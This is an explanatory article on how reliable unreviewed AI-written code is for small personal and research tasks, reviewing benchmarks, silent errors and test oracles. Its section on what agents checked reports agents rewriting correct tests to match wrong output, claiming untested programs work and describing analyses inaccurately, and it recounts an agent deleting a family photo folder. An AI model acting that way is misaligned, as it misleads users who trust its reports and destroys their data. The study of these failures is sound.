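# How reliable AI-generated code is in non-critical uses, and how to judge the acceptable risk

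## What counts as unreviewed AI-written code, and as a non-critical use?

AI-generated code is code that a large language model writes from a description in ordinary language. The first widely used tools appeared in 2021 and suggested lines or short blocks to a programmer, who saw each suggestion before accepting it. Coding agents, which spread from 2024 onward, write whole programs and run them, so a person can now get a working tool without opening any of its files. Unreviewed code is code that a person runs without reading it, whether or not anyone has tested it. Much of it does small jobs, such as renaming files, converting a spreadsheet or computing the figures for a paper.

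### What a coding agent does

A language model by itself can only produce text. A coding agent is the software around the model that turns some of that text into actions. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the software sends the model the user's request, a long set of standing instructions and a description of the available tools, such as one that runs commands on the user's computer. If the model's reply contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation. The model then writes its next reply using the updated conversation, and the process repeats.

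Unlike older chatbots, which left the user to find out whether a script worked, an agent runs the script, receives any error message and writes a corrected version, often many times before the user sees anything. One such agent, Claude Code, can run any command that the user could run, according to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works*. Its terminal sessions currently start in a mode that doesn't ask the user before most actions, while a classifier reviews them in the background and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop of running and correcting code normally ends when the model judges the task complete, which means that at first nobody else has confirmed that it is.

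A person with years of photos scattered over several folders asks an agent for a tool that renames each photo by its date and moves it into a folder for the right month. The agent writes the tool, the person runs it, and the folders look tidy. A researcher asks for a script that drops unusable rows from a file of survey answers, turns the written answers into numbers, compares two groups and prints a table for a paper. The script runs and the table appears. Neither of them has read any code, and nothing in the process required them to.

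### Vibe coding and agentic programming

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this way of working "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the practice, reports that the post drew about 4.5 million views. Collins English Dictionary made the term its word of the year. Karpathy described giving in to the vibes and forgetting "that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", a limit that many later users of the phrase dropped.

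In *Vibe Coding*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) tried in May 2026 to restore the term's narrow meaning, which is building software by prompting a model, trying out the result and prompting for changes, without looking at the code. Many professionals now let models write all their code but review it and care about its internal structure. *Agentic Programming* (Fowler, 2026) treats that as a separate practice in which people remain responsible for what the software does and how it works. Vibe-coded software can contain errors that "may not be manifest to the user", so Fowler would mostly keep it to disposable programs used by their author, or by a close group who understand and accept the risks.

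Usage is looser than this. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and uses two definitions. The minimum definition requires only that a person states the intent mainly in natural language and a model generates and revises the code. The stricter definition, which follows Karpathy, also requires that the person reads little or none of the code line by line and judges it mainly by its behaviour. Practitioners can hold both ideas at once. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) studied one programmer who described the method as not really digging into the code, but then insisted on reading and reviewing it.

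A finding about "vibe coding" may therefore concern code that somebody read with care. Code is unreviewed if the person who runs it hasn't read it, and this can differ from one part of a program to the next. Professionals use unreviewed code too. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for production systems, because the agents had become reliable enough at routine work. Willison, who had argued a year earlier for a firm line between vibe coding and agentic engineering, found this uncomfortable.

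### Reading, testing and understanding

Willison (2025) argued in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that code from a model becomes ordinary software development once a person has reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and can explain how it works. People tend to treat reviewing, testing and understanding code as one activity, and then wrongly assume that if nobody has read the code, nobody knows whether it works.

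The owner of the photos can test the tool without reading its code by copying a folder, running the tool on the copy, and counting the files before and after. This would expose a tool that loses files. A programmer could instead read every line, find it all sensible, and never try the tool on two photos taken within the same second. A test by the agent also doesn't count as a test by the user. Willison (2025) warned in *Vibe engineering* that an agent may claim a program works without having tested it at all.

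Understanding is harder to define because a person can understand the code or the problem. A researcher who cannot program may know the survey well enough to recognise an impossible result, while a programmer may follow every line of the same script and still not know which answer code means "refused to answer". A person who does not understand the code mainly loses the ability to repair it. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) contrasts Karpathy, who could step in when the model failed, with novices, who may not be able to. The literature calls the accumulated shortfall "cognitive debt", meaning the understanding that people put off when they accept code they have not fully grasped. Siddeeq and colleagues found it in 37 of the 155 sources that dealt with the developer's changing role, though those sources do not show how the debt grows over time.

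### Silent errors and the means of finding them

A silent error produces a wrong result without a crash, a warning or an obviously odd output, so the user may not notice it. For example, the photo tool could give the same new name to two pictures taken in the same second, so that one overwrites the other and the folder still looks tidy. The survey script could count a blank answer as "no".

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases from agents that analyse data. One agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it combined every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a neat table of 25 rows. Another lost a whole year of data when it joined two tables, even though the join ran successfully.

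Anyone who expected five rows would have noticed the first of these errors immediately, but the missing year is easier to overlook. Detectability is the chance that someone notices an error before it does harm, and it depends on the user and the occasion as much as on the code. If a photo tool puts every picture in the wrong month, the user will notice at once, but if it loses one picture among thousands, the loss may go unnoticed for years. Errors in data analysis tend to be hard to detect because a wrong answer has the same form as a right one. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a query that groups records by the wrong key, and an agent whose explanation mentions excluding trial accounts when its query had included them. In both cases, the user receives an answer that looks normal.

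A check is any step someone takes to find out whether code is right, from running it once to proving it correct. Most checks need an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare with the program's output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that result, a tester needs a rule from outside the test, which is that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

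The photo tool's output is easy to check, because the number of pictures should be the same before and after, and the owner remembers roughly when the wedding was. The survey script is harder to check, since the researcher would not need it if the answer were already known. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of how scientists test their programs, treats this as a general condition of research code, which people write to find unknown answers or to do calculations too complex to verify easily. In 30% of the studies it covers, the researchers reported the lack of an oracle (a way to tell whether the output is correct) as a challenge. As a partial substitute, the researcher could invent a handful of respondents, work out their result by hand, and see whether the script gives the same one.

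The invented respondents also provide an independent check, one whose expected answers do not come from the code or assumptions being checked. Suppose an agent writes the leap-year function and forgets the rule about centuries. If it then derives a test from that function, the test will treat 1900 as a leap year, and the faulty function will pass. Mughal and Bilal note that expected answers taken from existing code catch later changes to that code but miss a bug already in it. They rank a separately developed program as more independent than agreement among several versions written by one model, since those versions may contain the same mistake. They argue for this ranking conceptually and did not measure it.

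Containment limits what a program can reach or destroy, through measures such as backups, read-only access or a sandbox, which is an isolated environment in which the program runs. Running the photo tool on a copy of the folder is one example. Claude Artifacts, which Willison recommends for beginners, is another. It runs generated code inside a locked-down browser frame, where the code can load only approved libraries and cannot contact other sites. Some agents provide a little containment by default. Claude Code saves the contents of a file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that this cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases. A sandbox also does not correct calculation errors, so a survey script that counts blanks as "no" prints the same wrong table inside one as outside.

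### What makes a use non-critical

A non-critical use is one where failure causes limited, recoverable loss, mostly to the person who chose to run the code. Software in a pacemaker or railway signal is critical, and standards bodies sort such software into formal classes by the harm a failure could do. For less critical software, the judgment depends on who bears the loss, whether anyone can undo it, and how large it can get. These vary with the use and its setting, so a photo tool that is non-critical when run on a copied folder stops being non-critical when run on a family's only archive.

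Whether a use is personal is a poor guide to whether it is non-critical. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account in the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. According to the agent's explanation, in a screenshot quoted by Futurism, its script had run a delete command on what looked like a separate empty folder but was the photo directory. The command bypassed the computer's Trash and standard recovery tools failed, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, but Apple's support staff helped to restore the files through iCloud. The story rests on one man's posts, but the task was ordinary. Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them* presents a very similar job, including the removal of junk files, as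 a sample use.

The photos belonged mostly to someone who had not started the agent, so the case doesn't meet Willison's condition for carefree vibe coding, that a bug "hurts only you". The loss was reversible because a cloud service still had the files.

Size can also mislead, because a small program may be able to spend someone's money without limit. Willison mentions people who connected vibe-coded features to a paid service without a billing limit and ran up thousands of dollars in charges. Michels and colleagues report that three developers who ran about a hundred agents at once were billed $1,305,088.81 in thirty days. The developers defended the bill as a deliberate cost, but it shows how high metered charges can go when nothing stops them.

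Research code injures nobody when it runs and usually stays on one person's laptop, but its errors can lead people to believe false results. In 2015 the sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham retracted a widely reported paper that had found divorce becomes more likely when wives fall ill, but not when husbands do. Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015) printed the faulty line of code. It recorded any nonzero change in marital status as a divorce and treated missing values as nonzero, so people who had left the study counted as divorced. Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015) gives the published divorce rate as 32% and the corrected rate as 6%. After the correction, the effect remained only for wives who developed heart problems.

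People wrote that line, and people made a similar mistake in a survey of medical practices in 34 countries. Groenewegen, Boerma and colleagues (2022) withdrew *Task shifting from general practitioners to practice assistants and nurses* because they had recoded the answer "not applicable (no nurse in my practice)" as "yes" instead of "no". The co-authors, internal reviewers and the journal's referees had all missed the error. The survey script could contain either kind of mistake. In both cases, outsiders noticed the problem by comparing numbers. Two researchers working with the same marriage data had found a divorce rate of about 5% and wrote to ask why theirs was so much lower, and a reader of the medical paper saw that a figure didn't match the supplementary tables.

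A retraction corrects the record, but not everyone who heard the original claim hears about the correction. Nine years later, a commenter under Retraction Watch's article said they still knew many people who quoted the first version. The survey script is therefore non-critical only while its results are exploratory and just guide the researcher's next step. Once the results are reported for others to believe, most of the possible loss falls on people who never chose to run the code.

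## How often is current models' code wrong, and do their own tests show it?

Nobody has counted how often AI-written photo tools and survey scripts are wrong, because that would require knowing the right answer for each one. Researchers instead test models on tasks with known answers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had 15 models write programs for engineering calculations and compared the output with that of trusted programs. They also examined what agents had checked before submitting wrong code.

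### Seventeen engineering calculations

Finite element analysis predicts how an object such as a beam or a plate responds to a load. A program divides the object into many small pieces, sets up equations for each piece and solves them together. The 17 tasks ranged from covering a circle with triangles to simulating the vibration of a three-dimensional solid, and some repeated the same problem with different amounts of supporting code supplied. For each task, a model had to write a Python function from a specification of its inputs and outputs and a detailed description of the calculation. The function counted as correct only if its results agreed with a reference program's on every input in a fixed test set, which the model never saw.

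Each model tried each task five times, for 85 runs per model. In the study's basic setting, called single-pass, the model wrote its program in one reply and could not run it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with correct programs in 87.1% of runs. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%. Results varied widely between tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models got one of the circle-covering tasks right in all five runs. Another task asked for the formulas that interpolate values inside a particular kind of triangular element, and the models got it right in only four of 75 runs combined.

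Hamdi and colleagues also tested six of the models as agents that could run and revise their code. They built SimpleAgent, a minimal program that lets a model run Python in a fresh sandbox and submit its work once the latest run has ended without an error, and also used OpenHands, a general-purpose agent framework with file editing and web access. All six models did better with SimpleAgent than in a single pass. Claude Opus 5 rose from 78.8% to 85.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its rate to 65.9%, but GPT-5.6 Luna gained less than four points. Results with OpenHands were more mixed. Kimi K3 fell from 62.4% to 52.9%, partly because many of its runs used up their text allowance before submitting anything.

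### One attempt, one success in three, and three in a row

Success rates can answer several different questions, and the same set of results can look excellent or poor depending on which one a report chooses. Suppose a model tries a task n times and succeeds c times. Hamdi and colleagues compute three figures for each task and then average each of them over all 17:

Single-trial rate = c / n

Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

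Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when a is smaller than b. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. It is one minus the share of all possible three-trial groups that contain only failures. Pass³ estimates the chance that all three attempts succeed, using the share of groups that contain only successes.

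In the paper's example, a model succeeds in three of five trials at a task, a single-trial rate of 60%. Five trials contain ten different groups of three. Only two trials failed, so every group includes at least one success, and Pass@3 is 10/10, or 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 1/10, or 10%. These estimates are rough because there are so few trials. A model with a true 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 93.6% of the time, and in all three 21.6% of the time. Averaging over many tasks reduces some of this error.

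Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent gets at least one of three trials right on 96.5% of tasks (Pass@3) and all three right on 77.1% (Pass³), and its single-trial rate is 85.9%. The single-trial rate applies to a person who asks for a script once and runs whatever comes back, and it means about one wrong program in seven on these tasks. Pass@3 is relevant only to someone who generates several programs and can tell which one is right. A researcher who asks for three survey scripts and gets three different tables knows that at least two are wrong, but not which to believe. Pass³ applies to a person who has an agent write a new script for the same kind of job every month and relies on all of them.

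The failures were also concentrated in a few tasks. Opus 5 with SimpleAgent was right all five times on 13 of the 17 tasks, and all 12 of its failures fell on the other four. If every task had carried the same risk, it would have been right three times in a row about 63% of the time, rather than the 77.1% it achieved. The user's risk therefore depends mostly on whether the task is one the model tends to get wrong, and the task's description is a poor guide to that. Opus 5 simulated a vibrating three-dimensional solid correctly in every trial, but a vibrating one-dimensional bar in only one of five.

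Changing the model changes which tasks fail. On Senior SWE-bench, a test of general software work, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, each solving 33 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one. Two models with identical scores can therefore perform differently on a particular user's task.

### What the agents had checked before submitting wrong code

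The six models made 1,020 runs as agents. In 94 of these, the agent never submitted a program, which any user would notice. In the other 926, the agent submitted a program as finished, and 249 of those programs (27%) were wrong. The share of wrong programs was 12% for Claude Opus 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent had run some kind of check in all 249 cases.

Hamdi and colleagues sorted these cases into six kinds of checking failure. Three language models categorized each run using its record and the reference program, and a fourth resolved the 145 disagreements. The shares are therefore approximate. They add up to more than 100% because one run could have several faults.

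| Fault in the checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a perfect cube. The solver failed on a distorted shape. |
| Checks are too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a solver because it had properties that any correct solver has, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix. It also failed on a distorted shape. |
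| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to work out the expected answers. The program failed four of five outside checks. |
| The agent changes the test to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| The agent edits the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed. The new version produced a negative value for a quantity that can only accumulate. |
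| The test is too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

The two largest categories occurred together in 137 cases. A general check has some value because a solver without the expected symmetry is certainly wrong, but many wrong solvers also have that symmetry. Similarly, counting the photos will catch a lost photo but not one placed in the wrong month.

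However, more testing of the same sort can't reveal the shared errors. Kimi K3's misread parameter is a real example of the same problem as the faulty leap-year test, and more than a quarter of the wrong submissions had a fault of this kind. Agents change correct tests less often, but this is worse for the user because the agent had evidence of the error and discarded it. The passing tests are then misleading, as are some of the reports agents write about their own work.

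The experiment's setup partly explains the edits after testing. Fourteen of those 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which checked that the latest run had ended without an error but not that the agent was submitting the version it had run. Running the tests once more on the final file would easily close that gap.

Hamdi and colleagues also measured test-writing separately. They asked all 15 models to write tests, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones prepared for it. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing programs, had a rate of 49.9%. On the version of the plate-bending task with all the supporting code supplied, Fable wrote a correct program in all five trials, but none of its tests succeeded. So a model that is good at a calculation can still write tests that reject correct code or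 accept faulty code, at least when it writes them without running anything.

### A separate tester

Because of these failures, Hamdi and colleagues tried giving the testing to another model. One agent wrote the program and another wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not read its source code or the coder's conversation. It sent the coder comments and the names of the failing tests, kept its tests for the next version, and alone decided when the program was ready.

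With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 92.9% of runs produced a correct program. Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest figures in the study. With the roles reversed, 88.2% of runs produced a correct program and Pass³ was 84.7%. Oddly, the pair did better with the weaker test-writer as tester, but the difference is only four runs out of 85.

In one run, for example, Fable wrote a program to compute how a rubber-like material deforms, and Astra tested it. The first version matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra then tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation in response to Astra's comments, which left four failures. Next, Astra shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, which should simply have moved the object, but a point inside ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this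 to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests accumulated by then, as well as the study's own evaluation.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from separating the roles. Hamdi and colleagues compared the pairs with Astra and Fable each working alone in a single pass, unable to run its code. They didn't test either model alone as an agent, so some of the gain may come just from running and revising programs. The pairs also use more computing than one agent. The best pair cost $65.72 for 85 runs, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5 with SimpleAgent. Still, a tester that works from the description rather than the code addresses the shared errors directly, and the result is promising. It doesn't guarantee correct code, since testers approved all 170 programs in this experiment and 16 of them were wrong.

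### Crashes and wrong numbers

Two other studies from 2026, both of somewhat older models, also show a shift from failures that produce an error to failures that don't. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 programs that would not compile or that stopped with an error while running. The programs were solutions to programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust, written by GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the open model gpt-oss-120b and four small open models from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder families.

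Every program in this collection had already failed, so the collection can't show how often models fail. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer or took too long. They also left out Python, the usual language for research scripts, and the newest models. The study does show which mistakes cause the visible failures, and many are trivial. More than half of the C++ compilation errors came from forgetting to include a standard library. Gemini 2.0 Flash made that mistake 532 times in the C++ set, while the newer gpt-oss-120b made it once.

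For most of the programs, the model received the error message and tried again. When the original fault was a missing library, the second version fixed that fault in about 80% of cases but passed all the tests in only 12.4%. Programs that had crashed while running were harder to repair. Depending on the type of error, between a fifth and a third of them then ran but printed wrong output, while fewer than one in ten became correct. An agent that repairs its own code until the crashes stop can therefore replace a crash with wrong output that produces no error message.

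*Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on writing programs that solve physics and chemistry problems with quantum algorithms. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b, two Qwen3-Coder models and GPT-5.2, which did best. The experiment ran each program and compared its answer with a conventional solver's. If the answer was wrong, the model tried again, up to a limit of ten attempts.

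Success rates depended heavily on the problem. For a simple model of magnetism, the average across the five models was 29.5% at the first attempt, 78.5% by the fifth and 88% by the tenth. It rose from 0.5% to 9% for a chain of charged particles, and from 0% to 2.8% for electrons hopping on a lattice, the hardest problem. Stronger and weaker models also failed in different ways. When DeepSeek-V3.2 failed, it usually returned no usable code, often because it mixed explanations into the program. GPT-5.2 failed only 43 times on a hydrogen molecule, but in 39 of those the program ran and produced a wrong number.

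Baresi and colleagues found no significant benefit from telling the model the right answer. Their suggestion that developers could get correct programs in a few rounds without a reference answer seems too hopeful, because even when the experiment withheld the answer from the model, it still used that answer to decide whether to ask for another attempt. A developer without a reference answer has no way to know that the first four programs are wrong and the fifth is right. The study seems to show that repeated attempts help a great deal if something outside the model can tell whether a program is correct.

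### When an agent keeps extending its own code

The programs so far each did one fixed job, but personal tools tend to grow. The owner of the photo tool will soon want it to handle videos, then duplicates, then a second camera whose clock is wrong. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it at later checkpoints. The agent sees a few examples but never the tests.

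One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version runs simple text searches in Python files. Later versions must support two more languages, then search by the structure of the code, then fix what they find, and finally support three further languages. An agent that designed its first version around Python alone must redo much of the work. Other problems are close to ordinary personal tools, such as a backup scheduler that must later skip unchanged files.

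The benchmark gives three main scores. The strict score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests. The core score requires only the behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows. On the November 2026 leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score (16.3%), GPT-5.6 Sol the best isolated score (32.1%) and Claude Opus 5.5 the best core score (74.0%). The best strict score in the original paper was 14.8%, from GPT-5.5, and no agent in the paper finished any problem without failing at least one test. Newer models have improved more on the core score than on the strict one.

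For a personal tool, the core score of 74% is closer than the strict score of 16% to what a user would call working, though neither is quite right. The strict score marks a program down for mishandling odd inputs that its owner may never use, and a single early mistake can count against it at every later checkpoint. But even on the core score, the best agent failed about a quarter of the checkpoints, each time on something the specification stated explicitly.

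Agents also did worse as the programs grew. The average core score across the paper's agents fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Later requests may be harder, and an agent that crashes partway through a problem scores zero for the rest, so the accumulated code doesn't necessarily explain the whole decline. The code did get worse, though. Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, which are difficult to change safely, rose in 77% of the agents' sequences, compared with 53% of 473 Python projects from GitHub. On average, the agents' code was 2.3 times as repetitive or wordy as those projects. Instructions to write cleaner code produced a better first version but didn't stop the decline, and they slightly lowered the strict score.

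A person who never reads the code won't see this happening. If the pattern holds for personal tools, a photo tool that worked well when it was new deserves less trust after its fifth extension, and adding video support is a reason to test again that photos still go to the right folders.

### A comparison with human code

Much of the public discussion relies instead on the claim that AI code has 1.7 times as many problems as human code. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) is the source of this claim. It examined 470 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared software project, on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found an average of 10.83 issues per request in the 320 that AI had helped write, and 6.45 in the 150 that it treated as human-written. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI-assisted group.

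CodeRabbit's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* is a sponsored post on Stack Overflow's blog that recommends the AI code review tool CodeRabbit sells, so the company has an interest in the answer. It also had to infer which code was written with AI from signs such as commit messages or files left behind by coding agents. It assumed that people had written everything else, but admits that it can't guarantee this. If some of the "human" group was AI-assisted, the true difference could be larger or smaller than 1.7.

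The issue counts also don't measure failures. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that they came from automated tooling and include formatting, naming and readability. The severity labels seem inflated too. The same article gives 341 critical issues per 100 AI-assisted requests and 240 per 100 human ones, so the average human contribution would contain more than two critical faults. CodeRabbit counted issues per request, not per line, which makes longer requests look worse, and the sponsored post says that agents make very large changes easy. The company's two accounts also contradict each other on one finding. The original report says missing error handling is almost twice as common in AI-assisted code, while the sponsored post says that code is almost twice as likely to check for errors.

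The comparison is some evidence that reviewers found more to object to in AI-assisted changes in 2025. It doesn't show how likely a script is to be wrong, and it covers older models and code submitted for review. The ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people's own code is wrong, which for research code is often enough to matter.

### How far the rates carry over to small scripts

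The few studies that directly measured small scripts mostly recorded whether the script ran. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) collected 450 Python scripts for construction safety, which three models had written from 150 prompts. 384 scripts (85.3%) ran, and 66 crashed or timed out. A script that ran could still apply a safety rule wrongly, so at most 85.3% were correct. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) examined 240 input scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms and has its own command language. Only 32% of the scripts from models released before 2026 ran without an error at the first attempt, though newer models' results were notably different. A specialised language is a harder test than Python, which models have seen far more of.

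A small experiment is closer to the case of the researcher with the survey. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) describes 20 scripts that ChatGPT Codex 5.2 wrote for a single statistical problem, which human experts had previously tackled in a competition. Three didn't run. Two of the remaining 17 gave estimates off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, and several others were also extremely far off. Nobody would publish those numbers, so the scripts with moderate errors are the greater risk. Scripts that used one well-suited method did better than the weakest human entries, but worse than most human entries on one of the measures. The experiment covered only one problem and one older model, and the scripts differed in their statistical methods as well as in the correctness of their code. Still, it shows how much results can vary between scripts that the same model writes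 for the same problem.

Results for current agents come mainly from professional tasks, and they vary widely:

| Type of task | Best agent or model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web programming with the Rails framework | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 | 92% |
| Programming in Kotlin | Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% |
| Scientific workflows taken from researchers' work | GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% |
| Financial models in spreadsheets | GPT-6 Astra | 15.8% |

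Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each of the Rails test's 21 tasks three times in September. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The Kotlin figure dates from 20 November, and Snorkel AI lists the other two results among its benchmarks. The choice of tasks and the strictness of the marking account for as much of the spread in results as the models do.

That choice makes most benchmarks harder than everyday use. When Orlanski and colleagues assembled SlopCodeBench, they removed problems that a leading agent could solve in one go. Hamdi and colleagues chose tasks well beyond those in their earlier study. Both groups would probably have excluded a tool that renames photos by date, so a strict score of 16% doesn't mean that five out of six personal tools are broken.

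Other differences make everyday use harder. The finite-element tasks came with exact descriptions of every input, unit and convention, but a person who asks for a survey analysis may not mention that the number 9 means "refused to answer". A benchmark would count code that follows the request as correct, but the user can still get a wrong table because of the omission. Real files are also messier than test inputs, with missing dates, duplicate names and columns that change meaning halfway down.

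It seems reasonable to assume that about one in ten short scripts will be wrong when a current agent has written them from a clear description and run them. The best results on the finite-element and Rails tasks are close to that rate. One in four is a safer assumption for a tool built up over several requests or a calculation with special conventions. These rates are estimates based on similar tasks, and a careful count of errors in ordinary scripts could raise or lower them considerably. Agents usually fix crashes before the user sees the code, so most remaining errors will probably be in programs that run.

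## Which errors remain when the program runs and the output looks right?

A program that stops with an error message does little harm, because the user knows at once that there is no result and an agent can often repair the fault without help. Willison (2025) made this argument about invented functions and libraries in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. Such inventions had put many programmers off using models at all, but code that calls a nonexistent function fails the first time it runs. Willison worried more about mistakes that the interpreter, the software that runs the code, doesn't catch.

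A silent error usually does more harm than a crash because people build on the wrong result. If the survey script crashes, the researcher loses a few minutes. If it prints a wrong average, the researcher may write a paragraph about it, choose the next analysis because of it and quote it to a colleague. The mistake may never be found, but if it is, the researcher must redo that work.

### What remains after an agent has fixed the crashes

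An agent gets an error message when its program crashes, but not when the program prints a wrong number. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measures the consequences. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The model had a description of each dataset's codes and answered every question three times, for 90 runs.

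With one attempt per run, 46 answers were right. Of the 44 failures, 21 were visible and 23 were silent. When the model could read its error messages and make up to three attempts, 69 answers were right and all 21 failures were silent. The 20 programs that had needed a repair all ran afterwards, but six of them gave wrong answers.

After repair, all the remaining failures were therefore silent, up from about half, although the number of silent errors hardly changed. Users who received an answer were still better off with repair, because just under a quarter of the answers were wrong, compared with a third from single attempts. The shift toward silent failures would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because 15 of the 21 visible failures came from the experiment's own safety filter, which rejected programs that imported a particular standard module.

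The error messages themselves made no measurable difference to the number of correct answers. In a control condition, the model received the original request again after a failure, without the error message, and it also got 69 answers right. An error message can help the model fix a program that doesn't run, but it doesn't indicate whether the user wanted unemployment as a share of the labour force or of the whole population.

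Other agents show a similar imbalance. Yan and colleagues audited a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plan. It delivered nothing on 84 of 1,054 tasks and a normal-looking wrong result on 405. *DataSpace* (2026) examined 136 failures by an agent running on Grok 4.5, and only 13 ended without an answer. In 60 of the others, the agent found the information it needed but added or omitted columns in the final table, an error that a user who knew what columns to expect might notice.

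### How fixing a crash can change an average

Suppose the researcher's survey asks on how many days people exercised last week. Eight people reply, and two of them leave the question blank.

| Respondent | Works at | Days of exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | 5 |
| 2 | Office | 3 |
| 3 | Office | (blank) |
| 4 | Office | (blank) |
| 5 | Home | 3 |
| 6 | Home | 2 |
| 7 | Home | 4 |
| 8 | Home | 3 |

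The agent's script uses pandas, the usual Python library for tables, and tries to convert the last column to whole numbers. It crashes, because pandas can't turn a blank into an ordinary whole number. The agent reads the error message and adds one line before the conversion:

`df["days"] = df["days"].fillna(0)`

The line replaces every blank with a zero, and the script now runs. It also changes the result:

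Office, leaving out the blanks: (5 + 3) / 2 = 4.0

Office, with blanks as zeros: (5 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2.0

Home, either way: (3 + 2 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 3.0

Among the people who answered, those who work at an office exercise more, but the script's table shows the opposite. The average for the whole sample falls from 3.3 to 2.5. The output looks plausible because zero is a possible answer and both averages are believable. The error can be detected from the count, which is eight although only six people answered, and from the lowest value, which is zero although nobody entered it.

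Filling blanks with zeros is correct if the questionnaire told people who had done no exercise to leave the box empty. In that case, leaving out the blanks would be the silent error. The researcher may know whether the questionnaire said this, but the data file doesn't show it.

### Requests read in an unintended sense

Agents tend to make such choices without mentioning them. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) deliberately made 51 prediction tasks ambiguous. One original task was to predict bicycle rentals, and its data had a column called "count". In the altered version, the agent had to predict "value", and the data had two candidate columns, "val_1" and "val_2", one of which was an artificial decoy.

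Five agents, including ones running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks. This is roughly the error rate of guessing, and the agents could hardly have done better alone because the data didn't show which column was intended. More worryingly, the agents told the user that there had been a choice in at most 4% of their final answers. When they could ask one question before starting, GPT-5.4 predicted the intended column in 71% of tasks instead of 27%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% instead of 26%.

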